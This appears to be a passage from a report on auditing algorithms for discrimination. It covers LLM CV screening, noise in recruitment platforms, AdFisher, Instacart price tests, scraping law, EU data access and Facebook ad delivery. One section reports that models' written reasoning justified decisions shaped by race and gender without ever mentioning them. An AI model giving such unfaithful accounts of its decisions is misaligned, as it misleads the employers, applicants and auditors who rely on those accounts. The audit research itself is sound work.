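Most of these prompts are much simpler than the ones an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this difference matters. They took real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero for the commercial models and below 2 percentage points for four openly available ones.

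They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The same instructions against bias no longer worked. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest difference in interview rates across all the experiments was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

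Meta's page includes language about diversity, which might have led the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases and found gaps of similar size. Requiring the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the gap in the Meta scenario, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Such interactions between instructions seem hard to predict, so an auditor would need to test the exact prompt an employer uses.

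Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates with the historically Black affiliations. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so this comparison isolates race less well than changing a name does. Still, the result suggests that deleting names from CVs may not stop a model from responding to race.

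### Why the studies disagree

Audits published in 2024 had already found bias in different directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. HR Dive reported that these models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent of the time. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that chat models favoured women and minorities. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice about dealing with a named person, for instance in a job offer, and found that the advice was less favourable for minority names.

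Real differences between models must explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other CV studies that tested the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

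An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked it for yes or no and got yes 91 percent of the time. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show in *Can AI Judge You?* how much the form of the answer can matter. They removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. A test this insensitive would probably also miss a small penalty for a name.

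The order of candidates also matters when a model compares several at once. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a small advantage for the candidate listed first. If an auditor always put the white name first, either effect could look like racial bias.

In their main result, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable demographic gap. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In each area they put 40 names on each of 12 base profiles and asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval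 from −0.5 to +0.2.

This is stronger evidence than most null results because the interval is so narrow. Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check that their method could detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero, so the ranking test could still have missed small effects. Their prompts were minimal, too. Karvonen and Marks also found near-zero gaps with simple prompts before they added company details, and the newer models might likewise show larger gaps with those details.

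Even a careful audit can create a gap by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, applications with Black names at first appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The schedule for this part of the experiment had assigned Black names to weaker applications. Once they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Studies also differ in what they compare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used CVs without names as a control and found that some models scored named CVs higher than nameless ones, while others scored them lower. If a model raises every named candidate's score by the same amount, this creates no gap between groups, but a study that compared only Black names with the nameless version would report favouritism towards Black candidates.

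An average can also hide large differences within single pairs. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on CVs and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, and other surnames. Yet GPT-oss-120b scored a weakened CV at 55 for "Pooja Nadar", the surname associated with the protected group, and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Another model produced a 23-point gap in the opposite direction for a different pair of surnames. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and any search through thousands of scores will turn up some extreme pairs. The examples are a reason to test those pairs again, but they are weak evidence of how a model treats either group.

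### Noise in two recruitment products

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group signed up for free trials as a small London employer and created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten for a legal officer (*Technical Annex*, 2026). It then submitted the same CV for ten test candidates, one to each listing. In a second round, all ten candidates applied to a single listing.

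Both platforms gave identical CVs different match scores. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that the differences on Talenteria were large enough to determine whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. It said it could not comment conclusively on each result without the test data and settings.

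Privacy International was not testing for discrimination by race or sex, but noise of this kind can easily produce a false accusation. Suppose a product's scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 8 points, and names make no difference. More than a third of the time, an auditor who submits the CV once as Emily and once as Lakisha will see a gap of at least 10 points. With ten submissions under each name, the average scores will still differ by at least 5 points about 16 percent of the time.

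The same noise can hide a real penalty. If the product took 3 points off Lakisha's score, an auditor who made ten submissions per name would detect the penalty only about 13 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 112 submissions per name, which could be difficult on a trial account.

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms give cleaner evidence of discrimination than human decision-makers do, because an auditor can test them repeatedly under controlled conditions. They accept that language models involve randomness, but say that the overall pattern remains stable. In support, they describe An and colleagues' study as 500 iterations of evaluation, but the study's preprint describes 500 reanalyses of random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the CVs. These reanalyses show that a few unusual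 CVs did not drive the result, but they don't show whether the model would give the same CV the same score twice.

Kim and Eisler's broader point still seems right for a fixed model that auditors can query freely, since enough queries will average out the noise. Commercial products are harder to test because the vendor may change them during the audit. Talenteria mentioned that models, prompts and scoring methods change over time. Auditors can reduce this problem by alternating the two groups' names throughout the test instead of running all of one group's names first.

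Privacy International also found that both platforms gave higher scores to CVs written by ChatGPT than to human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. If younger applicants used ChatGPT more often, this difference could create an unintended age gap in scores, which a matched-pair test that changed only the stated age would miss.

### Auditing with fewer queries

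Some vendors charge for queries or limit their number. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called BAFA that chooses which inputs to test. Unlike a matched-pair experiment, BAFA estimates whether a model ranks people less accurately in one group than in another.

Their measure of accuracy is the AUC: the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the AUC is 0.90 for men and 0.85 for women, the gap is 0.05. The method works as follows:

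1. Query the model on a small starting sample, balanced across groups.
2. Train two smaller models to reproduce the scores seen so far. Push one towards the largest gap that still fits those scores, and the other towards the smallest.
3. Take the two gaps as the upper and lower limits of an interval for the true gap.
4. Find the untested inputs on which the two smaller models disagree most, and query the audited model on those.
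5. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

BAFA needs fewer queries because it skips inputs whose scores would hardly change the estimate. In a test on a hate-speech detection system into which Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately built a severe bias, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. For a task closer to hiring, in which GPT-4.1-mini identified people's professions from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The difference was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, at 148 queries against 212.

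The auditor needs a large set of examples with known correct answers and known group membership. For biographies, the correct answer is the person's actual profession, but for hiring, there is often no agreed answer about who should have been interviewed. The method can efficiently show that a disparity exists, but the auditor would still need a matched-pair experiment to show that race or sex caused it.

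### A model's stated reasons

The reasons a language model writes for its decisions may not reveal why a gap exists. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap. They searched it for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender.

The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, in a scenario where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for white and male ones. For 63 CVs, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. In every case, the model's reasoning justified the decision without mentioning race or gender. A few flips may have been random, but randomness would not explain such a large gap in one direction.

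A model's reasons may sound sensible for each candidate separately, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two versions. An employer therefore cannot rebut a matched-pair result just by producing neutral explanations from the model. Written assessments can also be wrong about ordinary qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications and asked models to mark which ones were present, detection ranged from 26 percent of removals for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

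A model's answer about whether race mattered can depend on how the question is worded. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about the purpose of the requests they had received. When given a list of options, the models labelled 74 percent of one set of rankings as fairness tests, although the candidates in those rankings did not differ by race or sex. When the question was open-ended, the figure was 5 percent.

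Asking a model for reasons may also change its decision. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment with Meta's company description, models showed the racial gap when they answered yes or no directly, but not when they reasoned first. An auditor who turns on written reasoning to investigate a screening tool that normally gives one-word answers may therefore be studying a system that behaves differently from the tool itself.

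If a model wrote that it had marked a candidate down for being a woman, that would be a good reason to run a controlled test, and it might help show that sex affected the decision. It would not show that anyone at the employer or the vendor wanted this to happen. Crandall's testimony about SABRE was evidence of intent because he ran American Airlines and was describing the company's purpose. A model's explanation is not evidence of a company's purpose in the same way, though it could become relevant to intent if managers read it and kept using the system unchanged.

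Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, but this requires access to the weights, which black-box auditors don't have.

### From a bare model to an employer's system

Most of these experiments tested models on their own, with prompts the researchers had written. A recruitment product may use the same model but remove names first, extract only certain facts from the CV, or combine the model's score with fixed rules. The employer then adds its own job criteria and cut-off, and a recruiter may overrule the result. Any of these steps could remove a gap found in the model alone or create a new one.

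The cut-off is especially important. With the same prompt and candidates, the models Gao and colleagues tested called back between 13 and 91 percent of applicants. An employer with few interview places would need a stricter cut-off than one that passes 91 percent, and the racial gap might be different there. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another. They recommend testing the model and the decision rule together for each type of job.

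Privacy International came closer to real use by testing products, but it used trial accounts and its own job descriptions, and Manatal had labelled its AI features as beta. A paying customer with different settings might get different scores. The results are evidence about those products as configured in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about any particular employer that uses them.

An auditor can attribute a gap to one employer only with records of that employer's decisions or a test of its live system. A live test requires sending fictitious applications to real vacancies, which carries the same risk of detection as experiments on human employers. The low cost of querying a model is therefore little help.

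## Scraping, simulated users and volunteers' data

Auditors know every difference between two CVs they send to a language model, but not every difference between two visitors to a website. A search engine or online shop may vary its pages by time of day, location and the visitor's history, which it tracks through cookies (small files that a site stores in the browser). Many companies also run A/B tests, randomly showing people different designs or prices to find out which work better. Two people of the same race and sex can therefore see different pages, so a difference between one man's page and one woman's page is very weak evidence of discrimination.

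Auditors can send queries from a script, simulate whole users, or collect what volunteers see. Scripts and simulated users give auditors more control over the visitor, but volunteers are more like the platform's usual users.

### Scripted queries and arrest advertisements

A script lets the auditor control the wording of each query, clear the cookies before sending it, and send every query from one location. Conditions can still change during the audit, for instance when an advertiser uses up its daily budget, so the auditor should randomize the order of the queries, as in a matched-pair experiment. If the site runs A/B tests and reassigns visitors on every visit, the tests only add noise, but if it assigns visitors by IP address, the script may receive only one version of the page throughout the audit.

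The results show what a visitor with no history sees, which may not be what a regular user sees. Some sites also treat automated visitors differently from human ones.

In 2012, a search for "Latanya Sweeney" could bring up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and its database had no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although it had arrest records for all three names. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether these examples were part of a pattern.

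The advertisements appeared only when a search matched a first and last name on which the company had bid, so invented names might not have triggered them. Sweeney took 63 first names, mostly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV experiment and a study of California birth records, and collected 2,184 full names of real people who had those first names. Where she could find a photograph, 88 percent of the people with Black-associated names appeared to be Black, and 96 percent of those with white-associated names appeared to be white. She then searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters website, which also carried Google's advertisements. These are the results for Instant Checkmate:

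| Site | First names | Advertisements shown | Suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-associated | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-associated | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-associated | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-associated | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Before rounding, the gap was about 11 percentage points on both sites, and both gaps were statistically significant. The percentages leave out names for which no Instant Checkmate advertisement appeared. On Google, the company's advertisements appeared 366 times for 835 Black-associated names but only 66 times for 1,349 white-associated names, a much larger difference than the gap in wording. This difference is harder to interpret because no public-records advertisements appeared on Google for Amy, Emily, Molly or Luke, while many appeared for the same names on Reuters. That could reflect when or how Sweeney ran those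 searches, or which names the advertisers had bid on for Google's own site.

The significance test also treats each advertisement as separate evidence, but the 1,126 advertisements on Reuters came from only about 60 first names. The wording varied widely between names of the same race. Arrest wording appeared 81 percent of the time for "Dustin", a white-associated name, and only 25 percent of the time for "Imani", a Black-associated name. If Google's system responded to individual first names, the evidence for a racial pattern is weaker than the p-value suggests.

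A single search also shows little about how the system treats one person's name. Sweeney's list accidentally included 62 full names twice. On Reuters, the two searches for each name brought up different advertisements for 37 names, the same advertisement for seven, and none for the other 18.

Instant Checkmate wrote several versions of its advertisement and placed the bids, while Google's system delivered the advertisements. The company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, not first names. If that is true, the disparity arose after Google received the texts. People might have clicked on arrest wording more often when the name sounded Black, for instance, and Google's system might have learned to show it more often for those names. Sweeney's searches could not confirm the company's account, so they are good evidence of a disparity but do not show who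 produced it.

### Simulated users and AdFisher

An auditor can give a sock puppet a history as well as a query. The auditor opens a fresh browser, has it visit certain sites or change certain settings, and then records the content it receives. The auditor can assign these histories at random, as researchers do with the names on CVs.

It can still be unclear which part of the browsing history mattered. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) had browsers visit 100 websites about substance abuse. Those browsers later received more than 3,300 advertisements for one rehabilitation centre, while browsers that had visited none of the sites received none. Google might have inferred an interest in addiction. But the centre's own website was among the 100, so the centre may just have been advertising to previous visitors, a common practice known as remarketing.

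To study gender, Datta and colleagues used a clearer signal. Google had an Ad Settings page on which users could state their gender, and AdFisher, the researchers' software, could change that setting directly. Their main experiment, in May 2014, worked like this:

1. AdFisher opened ten fresh browsers on one machine, then set five of them, chosen at random, to female and the other five to male.
2. All ten visited the 100 most popular websites about employment.
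3. When all ten had finished, each repeatedly loaded the *Times of India* website and recorded the text advertisements that Google supplied.
4. AdFisher repeated this with new browsers until it had run 100 blocks of ten. This took 45 hours and collected 43,393 advertisements.

The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and the supply of advertisements changed over the two days. They therefore compared each browser only with others that ran at about the same time. Statisticians call this blocking, and it prevents changes over time from being mistaken for an effect of gender.

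#### Choosing what to test

The browsers saw hundreds of different advertisements. If the researchers had searched for the one with the largest gender gap and then tested it on the same data, they would probably have found a statistically significant difference by chance. Sweeney had avoided such a search by looking for arrest wording, but she had to notice that wording first.

AdFisher automated this step with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. It trained the classifier on 900 browsers to predict each browser's gender setting from the advertisements it had seen. The classifier gave each combination of headline and web address a weight, positive for one gender and negative for the other, and added up the weights of each browser's advertisements. AdFisher then ran the classifier on the remaining 100 browsers and used its accuracy as the test statistic, the number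 used to test whether the groups differed. The classifier was right 93 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

#### The permutation test

Many standard tests assume that observations are independent. Datta and colleagues doubted that theirs were, because the browsers drew on the same advertisers' budgets, so the advertisements shown to one browser could affect what was left for another. They used a permutation test, which relies only on random assignment. If the gender setting had no effect, each browser would have been shown the same advertisements whichever label it received, so the researchers could shuffle the labels and count how often the classifier did as well by chance as it had with the real labels.

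Suppose a block has ten browsers, and the classifier labels five as male and five as female. There are 252 ways to choose which five were really male. If the classifier gets all ten right, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, because only one of those assignments matches all ten labels. If it gets eight right, 26 assignments match at least eight labels, so the p-value is about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant.

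The held-out data contained ten blocks. Shuffling the labels within each block gives 252¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible assignments, so AdFisher tried a random million of them. Datta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000053, which is the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval. One gets this figure when none of the million shuffles does as well as the real labels.

#### The coaching advertisements

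The researchers looked at the classifier's most extreme weights to see what it had learned. The two ads that most strongly indicated a browser set to male were from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Together they appeared 1,852 times on browsers set to male and 318 times on browsers set to female. The more common of the two appeared at least once on 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones. The ads that most strongly indicated a browser set to female were for a general job listings site and a car dealer's parts service.

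Datta and colleagues ran five experiments on gender:

| Month and site | Sites visited first | Classifier accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, *Times of India* | Job sites | 93% | 0.000005 |
| May, *Times of India* | None | 48% | 0.77 |
| July, *Times of India* | Job sites | 55% | 0.20 |
| July, *Times of India* | Job sites and ten popular sites | 56% | 0.14 |
| July, *Guardian* | Job sites | 57% | 0.12 |

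The May result remains highly significant after a correction for running five experiments, but none of the July experiments confirmed it. When Datta and colleagues repeated the procedure in July, the coaching service's advertisements fell from 2,170 appearances to 48. All 48 were on male browsers, but the researchers judged them too few to establish statistical significance.

A test aimed at this advertisement from the start would have been more sensitive. The 48 appearances were spread over 15 browsers, and if the gender setting had made no difference, the chance that all 15 would be set to male was less than 1 in 30,000. AdFisher's automatic search is good for finding differences nobody predicted, but naming the advertisement in advance and counting it seems better for confirming one.

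Either way, the experiment shows more about the effect of the gender setting than about real users. All the browsers ran on one machine and had almost no history. A real woman looking for work would have had years of browsing history and might never have opened the Ad Settings page. Datta and colleagues did not claim that their results were typical of users' experience.

#### Why they could not assign blame

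The experiment showed that the gender setting caused the difference. But Datta and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them and others was responsible, because they could not observe the decisions being made.

Several causes would produce the same counts. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its advertisements mainly to men, which Google's policies allowed. It might have targeted some interest that is more common among men. Google's system might have predicted that men were more likely to click, without anyone instructing it to use gender. Or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women, leaving the coaching service with the male browsers.

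The researchers would have blamed both Google and the advertiser if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, but only the advertiser if it had got round Google's safeguards by targeting a proxy for gender. They thought it more likely that Google had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system" than that it had broken its own policies. They still considered the outcome discriminatory because, whatever its cause, it could widen the pay gap between men and women.

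Google and the advertiser each knew enough to use AdFisher to audit the other. An outside auditor can remove some of the uncertainty by buying the advertisement, since the auditor then knows what the advertiser asked for.

### Volunteers and the Instacart price tests

Volunteers bring their own accounts, devices and histories, so an auditor can see what a platform shows to real customers. But the auditor cannot assign them a race or an income, so a gap between groups could have many causes. Volunteers may also differ from other customers. The auditor can still control the task by having everyone look for the same thing at the same time.

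In September 2025, the US non-profits Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative (a think tank) and More Perfect Union (a news organisation) took this approach to study Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people took part in five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, DC. In each session, everyone chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to a basket. They then sent in screenshots of the prices and answered questions about themselves. In most sessions they chose in-store pickup so that delivery could not affect the prices.

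The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions, leaving those of 193 people. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23 percent. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93. Across the five stores, basket totals varied by about 7 percent.

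Most shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. A Target store in Saint Paul had seven such groups. Random errors in the screenshots would not produce this pattern, and price changes over time are an unlikely explanation because everyone shopped at once.

The researchers then compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. This is useful evidence against a large racial or gender gap, but the study could easily have missed a small one, or a larger one at a single store. The totals from a Target store in Ohio imply that basket prices had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent. If prices varied that much everywhere and 40 of the 193 shoppers belonged to a minority group, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of about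 1.2 percent.

Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data in the tests. The lack of group differences fits this account but does not prove it, because prices could have depended on something the survey did not cover. Instacart also said consumer goods brands using its advertising product might use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

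The study shows how easily an A/B test could look like discrimination. At the Ohio store, two shoppers picked at random would have seen different totals more than half the time. An auditor who compared one man with one woman there would probably have found a price gap, even if Instacart ignored sex when setting prices. Instacart intended to charge people different prices, but that isn't evidence that it intended to charge any protected group more.

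Responsibility for the prices was also less clear than it first appeared. Instacart said that retailers set the prices and that only ten of them were running tests. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it scraped Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

The campaigners estimated that the variation could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 percent of a year's grocery spending, so the estimate compares a household that always gets the highest basket price with one that always gets the lowest. If the tests were short and random, as Instacart said, few households would keep getting the highest or the lowest price.

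Instacart had ended the Target tests before the study came out. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that on 22 December 2025 the company said it was ending the wider programme too. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating Instacart, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). The audit found no discrimination by race or sex but still had an effect, probably because many shoppers thought random price differences were unfair too.

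### Terms of service and US computer crime law

Most large platforms' terms of service forbid automated data collection and false accounts. A platform can close the account of a researcher who breaks these terms, or sue for breach of contract. The fear of prosecution that Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014 came from the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms defined what was authorised, creating an account for a fictitious jobseeker could be a federal crime.

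Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. Some of them wanted to test employment websites for discrimination using invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, DC, held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not be criminal. The decision helped researchers, but other courts did not have to follow it.

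The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had accepted money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because it read the Act as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and he had only misused information he was entitled to obtain. The majority described the test as whether the gates are up or down, but left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

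After *Van Buren*, scraping pages that anyone can open seems unlikely to be a crime. The law is less clear when a researcher uses a false account to get past a login, or continues after the platform has blocked them. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges, but a later administration can change this prosecution policy.

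A platform can still enforce its contract. The data company hiQ won early rulings that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act, but in 2022 a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Working with volunteers does not always avoid the problem either. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser plug-in let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw.

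Platforms have also closed some official routes to their data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023 to its API, an interface through which software can request data directly. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the following year.

### Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

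The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. This right covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, and only research on "systemic risks", which include discrimination and harm to fundamental rights. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes under Article 40. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), they can request non-public data, but a national regulator has to vet them and approve the request.

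The route to non-public data could solve problems that scripts and sock puppets cannot. Ohme and Seiling mention exposure logs, which record what a platform showed to whom. With these, a researcher could study real users instead of simulated ones. Researchers have also asked for data on platforms' A/B tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Those data would let an auditor distinguish a random price test from a price difference linked to group membership.

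To get access, researchers must be free of commercial interests, meet data security standards, show that they cannot get the data from public sources, and file a separate application for each platform. The regulator in their own country can help assess the request, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

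The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. In May the European Commission and national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. Bruns reports that regulators had approved no applications under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026.

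Researchers have had more success with public data, though this depends very much on the platform. Bruns cites tracking figures showing that X rejected about three quarters of applications for access to it, while TikTok approved about three quarters. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its researcher-access obligations and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

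In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the Act's list as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). LinkedIn was already on the list, so researchers can request data about how it displays jobs. But Article 40 would not normally apply to a firm that sells screening software to employers, however many applicants its software ranks.

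## Experiments that place advertisements to test ad delivery

An auditor who buys an advertisement knows what audience the advertiser requested, information that Datta and colleagues lacked. If the auditor asks a platform to show a job advertisement to both men and women, and mostly men see it, the advertiser's choice of audience cannot be the reason. Researchers call this uneven audience a skew.

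That still leaves several possible causes, and later experiments eliminated more of them. Most took place on Facebook, whose owner is now called Meta.

### How an advertisement reaches a person

1. The advertiser supplies text, an image and a link, and defines a target audience, either by traits such as location or by uploading a list of people.
2. The advertiser sets a budget and an objective. "Reach" asks the platform to show the advertisement to as many people as possible, while "conversion" asks it to find people who will take some action, such as applying for a job.
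3. When someone in the target audience opens the site, the platform runs an auction among all the advertisements aimed at that person. It usually places the bids on the advertisers' behalf.
4. The platform shows the person the advertisement that wins.

Ad delivery is the platform's part of this process, in which it chooses the members of the target audience who see the advertisement. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

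total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants. The advertiser sees neither the prediction nor the individual bids.

Suppose an employer bids 50 cents per click and the quality score is worth 0.2 cents. Meta predicts that a certain man has a 2 percent chance of clicking and a certain woman a 1 percent chance, so the advertisement is worth 1.2 cents in the man's auction and 0.7 cents in the woman's. If the best competing advertisement is worth 1 cent in both auctions, only the man sees the job advertisement. Now suppose the woman's chance of clicking is also 2 percent, but a cosmetics company's advertisement is worth 1.5 cents in her auction. Again, only the man sees the job advertisement, and the employer gets the same report.

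Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, set out the main causes that an auditor has to separate. With users' reactions listed on their own, they are:

| Possible cause of a skew towards men | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser targeted men | Buy the advertisement and target a balanced audience |
| The advertiser asked for clicks, and men click more | Run it again with the reach objective |
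| Other advertisers pay more to reach women | Run two different advertisements at once, with the same budget and audience, and compare them |
| More men were online | The same comparison |
| Men reacted better to the advertisement, and the system learned from this | See whether the skew is there from the start, or use images that people cannot see |
| The platform predicted from the content that men would be more interested | Change only the content |

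Small settings can also affect an experiment's results. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment for letting Meta choose where each advertisement appeared, for example on Facebook or Instagram, because this gave the two audiences another way to differ.

### The price of reaching women

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker placed an advertisement on Facebook for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran it in 191 countries and targeted everyone over 18. They initially set the maximum bid at 20 cents a click, then raised it to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the advertisement was not reaching enough people.

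The draft that Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) circulated before publication gives the totals by age. An impression is one showing of the advertisement to one person.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Extra impressions for men | Clicks per 1,000 impressions (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 1.3 / 1.5 |
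| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 1.2 / 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 1.5 / 2.1 |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 1.6 / 2.1 |

Overall, men received about 28 percent more impressions than women. Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations. Lack of interest among women did not seem to be the cause, because women clicked more often than men in every age group. Nor was the cause a shortage of women on Facebook. The skew was also unrelated to World Bank figures on women's education, employment and general inequality in each country, which suggests that the system had not learned it from local attitudes to women's work.

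They concluded that price was the main reason. Separate data on advertising costs showed that women were more expensive to reach than men, especially at the ages where the skew was largest. Records from an online retailer suggested that other advertisers would pay more to reach women because women who clicked were more likely to buy something. An algorithm that tries to get the most clicks for the money will therefore show the ad to more men, even if nobody involved has an opinion about women in science.

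This explanation is plausible, but the study had no random assignment, which is why Lambrecht and Tucker called it a "field test." The click evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the women who saw the advertisement were not a random sample. If Facebook showed it only to the women it predicted were most likely to click, their click rate could be high even if Facebook predicted that most women were unlikely to click.

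The price difference was also small. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click cost around 12 cents for both sexes, with women's clicks only a tiny fraction of a cent more expensive. This may understate the difference, since an advertiser pays nothing for the auctions it loses. But price doesn't explain every case. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, ran a similar experiment aimed at high schools and found that girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, although advertising to each cost the same.

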